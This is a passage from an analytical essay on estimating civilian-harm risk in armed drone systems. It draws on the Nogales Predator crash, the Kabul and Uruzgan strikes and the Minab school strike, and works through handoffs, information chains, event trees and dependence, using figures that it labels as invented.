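The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The agency had allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed that he had not completed the handover exercises, either on the ground or in the air.

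The missed checklist step is only part of the explanation. The NTSB also listed repeated console failures, poor maintenance and weak oversight as factors. A log in the station had recorded 16 lockups since 12 December 2005, and the aircraft was only on its 118th flight, so another emergency switch between consoles was easy to foresee. In July 2004, a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had the same type of shutdown, but its crew restarted the engine. The design allowed one forgotten movement to stop the engine, and the only protection was a procedure, a type of safeguard that the Pentagon's safety standard ranks among the weakest.

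### Takeover times and errors

The usual figures for takeover times come from driving studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that drivers' mean time to take over from an automated car ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. It also cites evidence that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Individual times vary even more when there is no emergency. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe.

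A pilot can take control quickly and still need much longer to understand a fault. The Nogales pilot was at the controls when the engine-out warning appeared, but he still had not found the cause when the telemetry stopped 122 seconds later. He would have scored well on a measure of only how fast he took control. Drone operators may also need longer than drivers to take over, because they generally have to process more sources of information first, according to *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024).

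Air traffic control is a closer comparison than driving for shift changes. In the US Air Force review *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, Tvaryanas (2006) found no human factors studies of drone handoffs and used studies of air traffic controllers instead. In one experiment, controllers performed markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over. In another study, errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes, and nearly half occurred within 30 minutes.

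The second finding is weaker than it sounds because it counts errors, and an engineer also needs the number of errors per hour worked. If every controller worked for exactly an hour, half of the errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if the risk never changed. Some sessions also end before the fourth quarter of an hour, so more errors would fall in the first 15 minutes even at constant risk. Tvaryanas reports a similar cluster of operator errors early in the duty periods of Predator crews, which is suggestive but needs the same correction.

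Avoiding handoffs also carries risk, because operators' performance can decline over long shifts. Predator operators' reaction times rose by 7.1 to 17.8 per cent over an eight-hour shift. In an Army study, crews on flights of eight to ten hours became worse at detecting targets at night, while crews on three-hour flights did not.

The Nogales aircraft typically flew for 14 hours, and its pilots rotated every couple of hours. Turns of exactly two hours would mean six changes per flight. If the crew performs poorly for five minutes after each change, that adds up to 30 minutes, or 3.6 per cent of the flight. If the effect lasts 15 minutes, the share is 10.7 per cent.

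### Loss of link and onboard guidance

When a radio link fails, control passes from person to machine without any offer or acceptance. Hobbs divides the event into three stages. In the first, the aircraft keeps following its last command while a timer runs. If the timer expires, the aircraft enters the second stage and starts a stored procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. In the third, the link returns and control goes back to the pilot.

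The timer stops the aircraft from turning for home at every brief interruption. One pilot found those turns such a nuisance that they set the timer to just under the length of the mission, which effectively disabled the procedure. The stored procedure can also go out of date, and pilots may have to update it as often as every ten minutes. At Nogales, the pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. The NTSB concluded that a higher setting would have improved the chance of regaining the link.

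Many drones in Ukraine already use onboard guidance for the last stretch of flight, so control also passes to software during the attack. An engineer has to establish whether the software has locked on to the specific vehicle the supervisor approved or only to a type of vehicle. If it has locked on only to a type, the software is selecting a target as well as guiding the weapon.

Even a lock on an individual vehicle can switch to another, for instance when two similar lorries pass each other. Trials with only one vehicle in view cannot detect this. Engineers would have to stage such crossings and count how often the lock switches. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent crossings without a switch would support a claim that the rate is below about 1 per cent for those vehicles and conditions.

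Without a link, only the weapon's own software can abort the attack, but even a working link does not guarantee that a person can. A bus might pull up beside the target, for example. A satellite link can add a second or more for the picture to arrive and the command to return. If the supervisor reacts as fast as the average driver, the order to abort takes nearly four seconds to reach the weapon, which then still has to turn away. The comparison with drivers is rough, but it suggests a supervisor cannot count on stopping an attack in its last few seconds.

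Hobbs warns that control inputs made while the link is down may cause sudden changes when it returns. On an armed drone, the worst such input would be a delayed approval. If the supervisor presses "approve" during an outage and the system delivers the command a minute later, a different vehicle may be in the centre of the picture. This is another reason to make each approval expire quickly and apply to only one tracked vehicle.

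### The effect on wrong approvals

Suppose that one alert in ten arrives during a handoff, and that the supervisor then rejects only 20 per cent of false alerts instead of 80 per cent (both handoff figures are invented). The 19.6 false alerts per search divide as follows:

- Outside handoffs: 17.64 × 0.20 = 3.53 wrong approvals
- During handoffs: 1.96 × 0.80 = 1.57 wrong approvals

Total wrong approvals rise by 30 per cent, from 3.9 to 5.1 per search. Handoffs account for a tenth of the alerts but almost a third of the wrong approvals. If the supervisor still approves 17.1 real targets, the share of approvals that are right falls from 81 to 77 per cent.

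Over the whole search, the supervisor now rejects 74 per cent of false alerts. A trial that tested only settled supervisors would give a rate of 80 per cent and would not detect the drop.

The share of alerts that arrive during handoffs may also be larger than the share of time handoffs take. *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications* describes an experiment in which operators could pass vehicles to one another and did so more often when more things went wrong. If crews hand off drones because alerts are building up, the one-in-ten figure could be too low.

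### Design measures

The simplest remedy for the invented drone is to block approvals until the new supervisor has settled in. About 3.8 alerts per search would wait, and reviewing them at a minute each would take less than four minutes. If the supervisor then judged them as carefully as the others, wrong approvals would return to 3.9. Some real targets might drive away during the wait.

Overlapping shifts have better experimental support. In the air traffic control experiment that Tvaryanas describes, the initial drop in performance was about half as large when the incoming controller had first shared control or watched and listened. If overlap also halved the drop on the invented road, the supervisor would reject 50 per cent of false alerts during handoffs, and there would be about 4.5 wrong approvals. Overlap requires two people on duty for part of each shift, and nobody has shown that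 the benefit is the same for drone crews.

Designers can prevent mismatched settings by blocking a transfer until the controls on both stations agree. Such a lock was proposed for the Predator B after the Nogales crash, but in October 2007 the NTSB still could not assess it because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. The case for it rests more on reasoning than on trials. The lock would have blocked the transfer at Nogales until the pilot moved the lever, but it could not detect a setting that was wrong on both consoles. It might also need an emergency override, which a pilot in a hurry could misuse.

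Earlier warnings help people prepare to take control. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* cites driving studies in which people with more time to take over reacted more slowly but drove better. Drivers also reacted later when an explanation came at the same time as the request to take over. The invented drone should therefore warn the supervisor before it returns control, and explain the reason in that warning. The software can give this warning only if it detects trouble early, and a sudden loss of the track would leave no time for one.

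The NTSB also recommended distinct alarms ranked by urgency and a backup pilot or someone equally capable. Both address failures that investigators saw at Nogales, where every fault triggered the same tone and a single pilot had to diagnose the problem while flying. A second person helps most if they have a defined task, such as reading the checklist aloud. The technician at Nogales was in the station throughout but did not prevent the error.

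Better records would show which of these measures work. The Nogales station did not record the crew's conversations, and the NTSB asked the agency to record pilots' conversations with controllers, other pilots and support staff. If an armed force also logged the time of every handoff and approval, engineers could replace the invented 20 per cent with a measured rate.

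## Passing target information between teams

Teams can also pass on information about a target without handing over control of the aircraft. Suppose the supervisor in the invented road example needs a commander's agreement before approving an attack, and can reach the commander only through an analyst and a liaison officer. A "possible match, half hidden by trees" can then reach the commander as a "confirmed target", even if everyone in the chain is honest.

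### How an assessment changes on the way

Caveats are easily lost because short messages are quicker to pass on and busy listeners want the conclusion. In a hypothetical case where the supervisor, the analyst and the liaison officer relay a message in turn, and each independently includes the caveat "half hidden by trees" 80 per cent of the time, the commander hears it in 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of cases.

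A team can also count one source twice. If the supervisor and the analyst both tell the commander that the vehicle is a match, their reports sound independent even when both are only repeating the software's alert. In that case, the probability that the vehicle is a target is still 48 per cent, not the 98 per cent that two independent matches would justify.

Sometimes people receive their own guesses back as facts. For example, a supervisor wonders aloud whether a lorry that stopped at a farm picked up weapons there, and an analyst writes in a summary that it did. An hour later, the supervisor reads that the lorry is carrying weapons. This looks like independent confirmation, although nobody has observed anything new.

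A doubt about a target can be passed on accurately and still fail to prevent a strike if it reaches someone without the authority to stop it. For example, an analyst who recognises a trader's lorry may be able to tell only the liaison officer, who can pass the message on but cannot cancel an approval. If the commander is busy on another line, the weapon may hit the lorry before the commander gets the message.

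### The Kabul strike of August 2021

*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul's airport, American officials had intelligence that another attack there would involve a white Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, told journalists that commanders at the airport and the strike cell, the team that ran the US drone strike, had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in 36 hours. Some of this intelligence agreed with the drone surveillance and some conflicted with it, according to a transcript from CNN (2021).

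On 29 August, analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. They followed the car for about eight hours, and a Hellfire missile from a drone destroyed it at 16:53. In the briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), McKenzie said the standard for the decision was "reasonable certainty".

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation that the ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents. Schmitt, Mazzetti and colleagues at the New York Times (2021) reported that he had stopped to collect a co-worker's computer on the way to the office, and that the heavy objects in his car were canisters of water for his family. The missile killed him and nine relatives. Seven of the dead were children, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict gives the ages of the youngest three as two, three and three.

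On a timeline, the assessment changed like this:

| Time | What people saw or heard | What they took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 August | Attackers will use a white Corolla | Some car of this type is dangerous |
| 29 August, about eight hours before the strike | A white Corolla stops at a suspect house | This is the attackers' car |
| During the day | Someone hands over a computer bag | The airport bomber had used one too |
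| During the day | There are heavy objects in the car | The car is carrying explosives |
| 16:51 | Children are at the site | Nothing, because nobody noticed them |
| 16:53 | A second explosion follows the missile | The car did contain explosives |
| About 17:15 | Staff learn that there were civilians in the courtyard | Leaders go on defending the strike in public |

The biggest leap was concluding that a particular white Corolla was the one described in the intelligence. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and saw no reason to question the intelligence. He told reporters that the failure was probably in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and to that car, Janes reported.

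Seeing where a car stops can help analysts identify the attackers' car, but only if they have the right house. Suppose that 5,000 white Corollas are driving around a city, one belongs to the attackers, and that one is 500 times as likely as any other to stop at the attackers' compound (all three figures are invented). From the description alone, the odds that any one car is the attackers' are 1 to 4,999. A stop at the compound raises them to 500 to 4,999, a probability of about 9 per cent. If the analysts have the wrong house, the stop provides no evidence and the probability is still 1 in 5,000.

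On the day of the strike, U.S. Central Command (2021) announced that it was confident it had hit the target, and took "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of explosives in the car. The military later attributed the explosion to a propane tank, according to *US general admits drone strike near Afghan airport* (Seyler and Martinez, 2021).

Better information was already circulating inside the command. Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which were public by 2023. In them, one staff member recalls an alert about civilians in the courtyard some 25 minutes after the strike. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, notes that within three hours analysts had assessed that the missile had killed at least three children. Yet on 1 September General Mark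 Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". Either those assessments had not reached him or he gave them less weight than the original identification.

### Said's findings and the dispute over accountability

In November 2021, Said reported that the car, its driver and its contents had posed no risk to US forces. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. He also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch, which the strike team missed at the time, according to Kaufman and Liebermann in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

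Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) lists the reviewer's three recommendations: strike cells should adopt procedures that reduce the risk of confirmation bias, the people involved should share more information during a mission, and the military should review how it checks for civilians before a strike.

The most direct way to counter confirmation bias is to assign a team to challenge the assessment. In Kabul, such a team could have asked how anyone knew this was the right house, and a member who watched only for civilians would have had two minutes to spot the children. The team would have needed the power to delay the strike and some independent information, so that it did not repeat the strike cell's mistake.

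Said tied his advice on confirmation bias to strikes under time pressure, in a passage quoted by Townhall (2021). The strike cell followed this car for eight hours, long enough for somebody to look into the house, but it couldn't give all that time to one car. Said told reporters, in a briefing covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the cell was dealing with several threats and tracking several vehicles at once.

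The sharpest criticism concerned accountability. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said found no criminal negligence and left commanders to decide whether any accountability was appropriate. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby later told reporters he did not expect any "issues of personal accountability". He blamed a breakdown in process and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership, according to Good Morning America.

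The Intercept (2021) objected that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* called Said's proposals fairly modest and rejected the idea that these were simply honest mistakes made in the moment. It argued that a drone strike involves complex analysis, unlike a checkpoint gunner's decision to fire on a speeding car.

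That objection is strong here, because the car was mistakenly linked to the intelligence hours before the missile hit. This does not mean that any particular person was negligent, and fear of punishment could make people less willing to record their doubts. But if a process failed, an engineer needs to know who was responsible for each part of it. An assessment of the invented drone should name the person who must check that a report and a vehicle belong together.

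### The Uruzgan strike of February 2010

The Kabul team misread what it saw. Eleven years earlier, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, signs of civilians were visible but did not change the decision.

On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents when a Predator drone spotted three vehicles about seven miles away, according to the Southeast Missourian. The troops mistook the some 30 civilians in the vehicles for a Taliban force trying to outflank them, and US helicopters fired missiles at the convoy. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

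Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale of the US Army led the official investigation. Its findings, and later work based on its files, give this picture of what each group had:

| Group | What it had | Where the message changed or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Video screeners in Florida | The drone's video | They could advise, but others ran the strike |
| Predator crew in Nevada | The same video, with signs that the convoy was civilian | The crew "ignored or downplayed" those signs |
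| Command posts | The job of analysing the threat for the ground commander | They failed to give him the evidence he needed |
| Ground force commander | The crew's inaccurate reports about vehicles miles away | He treated the convoy as hostile and ordered a strike |
| Helicopter crews | An attack order based on those reports | They fired |

The night's events show how the team came to depend on one camera. Three Chinook helicopters took off at 02:45 with an AC-130 aircraft as escort, according to Geographical Imaginations' essay on the strike, *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). The next part, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, describes how the controller who directed aircraft for the ground force stressed that he needed a positive identification before anyone dropped a bomb. The commander thought the vehicles were still too far away and decided to wait. The AC-130 left at 05:34, and only the Predator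 remained. From then until the helicopters arrived, people in Florida, Nevada and Afghanistan could all discuss the convoy, but their reports came from the same video.

The controller's demand for an identification was a safeguard, but a crew that keeps hearing that the ground force needs one may look harder for rifles than for children. Stars and Stripes reported that, according to the official summary, two children had been visible among the vehicles before the strike.

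McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. The US Air Force (2010) emphasised that his report also found problems in communication, experience and decision-making among ground units and operations centres. The Air Force had an interest in sharing the blame because the crew was its own. But McHale's criticism of the command posts supports its point, and suggests that they could have failed to pass on even a perfect report from the crew in Nevada.

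A challenge team suits the Kabul strike, where the mistake was in the interpretation. In the Uruzgan strike, a direct line from the screeners to the ground commander would probably have helped more, along with a rule that any report of children suspends the attack until someone resolves it.

### What officials have said about the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles, not a drone, hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. By October, the Pentagon had published no findings, and its officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

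*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports unnamed officials' account of how the target data went wrong. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the U.S. military still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that people looked at the building again in later years without updating the database.

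The officials also blamed haste, since US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With more time, someone might have ordered a new picture, but time alone would not have put the 2019 note in the right database, since nobody had moved it there in almost seven years.

Some staff expected Maven, the software that combined the data, to flag outdated intelligence, which looks like automation bias. Its maker, Palantir, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. Such a misunderstanding can lead each side to assume that the other is checking how old the information is.

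The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that the targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. Commercial pictures from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings, so perhaps the military's pictures were older than reported, or perhaps nobody recognised what was in them. An age limit on evidence would address the first problem, and better analysis would address the second.

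### Auditing the chain

Engineers can look for these faults in an exercise, before a team attacks anyone. The team logs every claim about a vehicle with its source, its confidence and the age of the evidence behind it. For one vehicle on the invented road, the log might read as follows (the times and messages are invented):

| Time | Claim | Source | Confidence | Age of evidence | New evidence? |
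|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Possible match, half hidden | Software alert | 48% | 0 minutes | Yes |
| 10:04 | Match | Supervisor, repeating the alert | Probable | 4 minutes | No |
| 10:09 | Match from two sources | Analyst, citing the alert and the supervisor | Highly probable | 9 minutes | No |
| 10:15 | Confirmed target | Liaison officer, citing the analyst | Certain | 15 minutes | No |

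The claim became more certain three times, each time without new evidence. At 10:15 the probability is still 48 per cent, provided that the drone has been following the same vehicle. If the supervisor had studied the picture and judged it a match, that judgement would be new evidence and, on the earlier assumptions, would raise the probability to 81 per cent.

Over a whole exercise, the engineer counts the messages that made a claim more certain and calculates the share that did so without new evidence. If 15 out of 50 had no new evidence (again invented figures), the share is 30 per cent. The engineer can also test how reliable the team's terms are. If only 60 of every 100 "confirmed" vehicles turn out to be targets, a commander should take "confirmed" to mean a 60 per cent chance that the vehicle is a target.

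A log contains only what people wrote down, so exercise staff need a separate test for lost caveats. They can add a caveat at the start of the chain and check whether it reaches the commander. If no caveat is lost in 30 independent trials, the 3/n rule would support a claim that the chain loses fewer than about 10 per cent of such caveats.

The log should show who received each doubt, whether that person could stop the attack, and how long the doubt took to reach someone who could. If a doubt takes three minutes to reach the commander and the weapon hits two minutes after approval, a doubt that arises at approval comes too late. The log also makes it possible to set an age limit on evidence, so that nobody can approve an attack based on older evidence without a fresh look. The limit might be a few seconds for a moving lorry and some weeks for a building.

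Counting unsupported gains in certainty would probably not have caught the error in Kabul, because the team there kept receiving new evidence, and the bag and the heavy objects were real. The log should therefore also include an estimate of how likely each observation would be if the vehicle were civilian. An observation that is equally likely from a target and from a civilian leaves the odds unchanged. Seeing a man collect a computer on his way to work is almost equally likely in either case, so a whole day of similar observations would hardly change the probability that his car was the one in the report.

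## Combining the estimates into a figure for the whole system

An engineer who has measured the software, the supervisor and the handoffs separately still has to work out how often they together lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle. The usual tool is an event tree, which starts from one event, follows each later success or failure, and gives every branch a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees, alongside fault trees, to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

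### The event tree

For the invented drone, the starting event is a vehicle coming into view. The software then sends an alert or does not, and the supervisor approves or rejects the alert. The tree uses the earlier invented rates and assumes that the drone attacks every vehicle the supervisor approves. Multiplying along each branch gives these averages for a search of 1,000 vehicles:

| Vehicle | Software | Supervisor | Calculation | Vehicles | Outcome |
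|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Alert | Approves | 20 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 17.1 | Correct attack |
| Target | Alert | Rejects | 20 × 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.9 | Missed target |
| Target | No alert | Sees nothing | 20 × 0.10 | 2.0 | Missed target |
| Civilian | Alert | Approves | 980 × 0.02 × 0.20 | 3.9 | Wrong attack |
| Civilian | Alert | Rejects | 980 × 0.02 × 0.80 | 15.7 | No attack |
| Civilian | No alert | Sees nothing | 980 × 0.98 | 960.4 | No attack |

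The figure of 3.9 wrong attacks per search is an average. If wrong attacks happen independently of one another, about 2 per cent of searches will have none.

This tree covers only mistaken approvals. The fault tree for the same hazard had two other branches, one for a weapon that goes to a different vehicle after approval and one for a weapon that releases without approval. If the weapon switched vehicles in 1 per cent of attacks, an average of about 0.2 otherwise correct attacks per search would hit a different vehicle, which on this road would nearly always be civilian.

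### How weaknesses combine

The same multiplication applies when conditions are worse than the baseline. The number of correct attacks stays at 17.1 in every case below, because none of the changes affects how well the software detects targets or how often the supervisor rejects them.

| Case | Calculation | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 980 × 0.02 × 0.20 | 3.9 | 81% |
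| Baseline with handoffs | 980 × 0.02 × 0.26 | 5.1 | 77% |
| False alarm rate of 5% | 980 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 9.8 | 64% |
| The same, and the supervisor rejects only half the false alerts | 980 × 0.05 × 0.50 | 24.5 | 41% |
| The same, with handoffs | 980 × 0.05 × 0.53 | 26.0 | 40% |

The handoff rows assume that a tenth of the alerts arrive during a handoff, when the supervisor approves 80 per cent of false alerts. The approval rate for false alerts over the whole search is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26 at baseline, and 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53 with the weaker supervisor.

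Raising the false alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent multiplies the number of wrong attacks by 2.5. If the supervisor also approves half of the false alerts rather than a fifth, the number is multiplied by 2.5 again, so the two weaknesses together multiply it by 6.25. Two reviewers who each looked at only one of these weaknesses might both find it tolerable, and neither would see that the two together produce 24.5 wrong attacks.

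Handoffs do not follow this pattern exactly. They increase wrong attacks by 30 per cent at baseline but by only 6 per cent in the last row, because a supervisor who already approves half of the false alerts has less accuracy to lose. Even so, the team in the last row attacks more civilian vehicles than the 19.6 that the baseline software would attack without a supervisor.

### The assumption of independence

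The multiplication is valid only if the supervisor's 0.20 was measured on the software's own false alerts, not in a separate test on ordinary traffic.

Dust shows how much a separate test can hide. Take the earlier case in which a tenth of the vehicles are in dust and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent in clear air and 11 per cent in dust, an average of 2 per cent. Suppose also that the supervisor approves 15 per cent of false alerts in clear air and 65 per cent in dust (invented figures). If the engineer tests the supervisor on pictures of which a tenth show dust, the average is 20 per cent. Both averages match the baseline, but the wrong attacks do not:

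- Clear air: 882 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 1.3
- Dust: 98 × 0.11 × 0.65 = 7.0

The total is 8.3 wrong attacks, more than twice the baseline. Leaving out the handoffs would have undercounted wrong attacks by only 1.2, so in this example the independence assumption is the most optimistic input in the tree, even though it has no number there.

Engineers call this a common cause failure. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a course in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), gives the example of two valves on parallel pipes. If the valves share a design, a manufacturer, a workload and an environment, they are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest.

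If no joint test exists, the analyst can still try different degrees of dependence. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes the five levels in THERP, an early method of human reliability analysis: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. For the invented drone, the estimate rises from 3.9 wrong attacks per search at zero dependence to 19.6 at complete dependence, because the supervisor then approves everything the software gets wrong.

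Another approach is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on others. The engineer could add "dust" as a cause that raises both the false alarm rate and the supervisor's approval rate. Jackson and colleagues regard such explicit links as a main advantage over simpler models, which often treat their inputs as independent. They also warn that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get from experts, and each new link requires more of them.

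Assuming independence can occasionally overstate the risk. If the software's most common mistake were to flag a haystack under a tarpaulin, which any person would recognise, the supervisor would reject a larger share of its false alerts than of civilian traffic in general. But on the invented road the false alerts are mostly vehicles that resemble the target, so the assumption probably understates the risk.

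### Ranges and a simple simulation

None of the inputs is known exactly, so the engineer should replace each single value with a range. The last column of this table shows how the number of wrong attacks changes as one input moves from its lowest to its highest value while the other two stay at their middle values. With all three at their middle values, there are 5.1 wrong attacks.

| Input (invented ranges) | Low | Middle | High | Wrong attacks |
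|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 2.5 to 12.7 |
| False alerts approved outside handoffs | 10% | 20% | 50% | 3.3 to 10.4 |
| Alerts that arrive during handoffs | 0% | 10% | 20% | 3.9 to 6.3 |

In this sensitivity analysis, the false alarm rate affects the result most. The highest value for the supervisor's approval rate is also five times its lowest, but that rate has less effect because it does not apply to alerts that arrive during handoffs. The ranking depends on the ranges used, so if better tests narrowed the false alarm rate to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, the supervisor's approval rate would become the largest source of uncertainty and the next thing to measure.

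How much an estimate matters also depends on the outcome being calculated. The detection rate has no effect on the number of wrong attacks in this tree, but it strongly affects the number of correct ones. The earlier test range of 70 to 97 per cent would give between 13.3 and 18.4 correct attacks.

Changing one input at a time does not show how often several are bad together. For that, an engineer can run a simulation:

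1. Pick the low, middle or high value of each input at random, with equal chances.
2. Multiply them through the tree and record the number of wrong attacks.
3. Repeat many times and look at the spread of results.

Three values for each of three inputs give only 27 equally likely combinations, so the exact answer can be worked out by hand. For continuous ranges, a computer would normally draw values thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The 27 results range from 1.0 to 27.4 wrong attacks per search and average 8.4. The average is well above the 5.1 that the middle values give, because the ranges extend further above those values than below them. Eight of the combinations produce more than 10 wrong attacks, and three produce more than 20.

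This simulation still picks each input separately. Suppose instead that one cause, such as bad weather or a rushed operation, makes all three low, middle or high together. The average rises to 11.2, and the chance of more than 20 wrong attacks rises from 11 to 33 per cent. Running the simulation thousands of times does not correct a wrong assumption about how the inputs are related, and the smooth curve it produces can make that assumption harder to notice.

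### From one aircraft to a fleet

Every drone of the same type runs the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them. Suppose that an armed force has 50 of the invented drones, each making one search a day, and that an update carries a 1 per cent chance of a fault that raises the false alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent. A faulty drone makes 5.9 extra wrong attacks per search. (The fleet figures are invented too.)

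If each drone develops the fault independently, the expected number of extra wrong attacks is 50 × 0.01 × 5.9 = 2.9 a day, and the chance that five or more drones have the fault is about 1 in 7,000. If either all the drones have the fault or none do, the expected number is still 2.9, but there is a 99 per cent chance of no extra wrong attacks and a 1 per cent chance of 294 a day. Readers of an assessment that reported only the average could not tell the two fleets apart.

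The damage depends on how quickly someone notices the shared fault. After three days, it would have caused about 880 extra wrong attacks. Crews might notice sooner because the fault would raise the number of alerts from 38 to 67 per search. Pooling the records of 50 aircraft would also provide evidence 50 times as fast as one aircraft could. A fault that sent weapons to the wrong vehicle after approval would not change the number of alerts, so it could go unnoticed until people investigated the wreckage.

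*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a fault shared by several military aircraft. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, all the onboard computers on eight aircraft shut down as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. The line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to crossing it.

Scharre contrasts this with people, who are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake across a whole battlefield. That seems right for slips, but less so for habits that people learn together. He reports that an Army investigation of the Patriot shootdowns criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" across the Patriot community. Fifty supervisors who took the same course might all approve the same kind of false alert.

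A large fleet also creates more opportunities for rare errors. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation tiny. Scharre points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft might sound safe to a policymaker but could lead to hundreds of attacks over millions of encounters.

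### Severity and missed targets

A count of wrong attacks leaves out how many people each one harms. Suppose 49 of every 50 civilian vehicles on the invented road carry two people and the other is a bus carrying 40. The average is 2.76 people per vehicle, so the 3.9 wrong attacks in a search would hit vehicles carrying about 11 people in total. The chance of hitting at least one bus would be about 7.5 per cent, if the team mistakes buses for the target as often as other vehicles.

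Correct attacks can also kill civilians. If one in 20 killed a bystander, that would add about 0.9 deaths per search, and better target recognition would not prevent them.

The team also leaves 2.9 targets unattacked in each search, and those vehicles may later be used to kill someone. The drone makes 17.1 correct attacks and 3.9 wrong ones, so by the earlier comparison of harms, it does more good than harm only if a wrong attack is less than about 4.4 times (17.1/3.9) as bad as a missed target. In the worst case, with 26.0 wrong attacks, using the drone makes sense only if missing a target is worse than attacking a civilian vehicle.

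At the earlier ratio of 99 to 1, the drone would have to make fewer than 0.17 wrong attacks per search. The baseline figure is 23 times that limit.

### Comparison with the alternative

If the drone stays on the ground, the armed force may send a crewed aircraft instead. Suppose that the crew would attack 10 of the 20 targets and 3 civilian vehicles on the same road (invented figures):

| | Drone at baseline | Drone with handoffs | Crewed aircraft |
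|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attacks per search | 17.1 | 17.1 | 10 |
| Wrong attacks per search | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Wrong attacks per 100 correct ones | 23 | 30 | 30 |

The crewed aircraft is safer per search, the measure that suits a single mission. For a force that will keep searching until it has destroyed a fixed number of targets, risk per target is more suitable, and the drone at baseline is safer by that measure. This advantage disappears once the handoffs are included. A comparison should therefore include the weaknesses of both options and the risk to the aircraft's own crew.

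Good data for such comparisons are rare. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, cites an earlier study by Larry Lewis, which found that civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan were ten times as frequent for drones as for crewed aircraft. This surprised people who had expected the drones' better cameras and small warheads to make them safer. Lewis pointed to the wider targeting process, including a complex chain of command and barriers to sharing information. CNA notes that the result is specific to that time and context. It doesn't report the counts behind the ratio, and drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different kinds of missions. The finding still supports comparing whole teams, because someone comparing only the aircraft would have predicted the opposite.

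### The normal accident objection

An event tree contains only failures that someone has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in some systems the worst accidents come from combinations nobody could list. A system is prone to them if it is both complex, so that parts with no obvious connection can affect each other, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Accidents in such a system may be rare, but over a long enough period they are inevitable, and nobody can predict their rate accurately.

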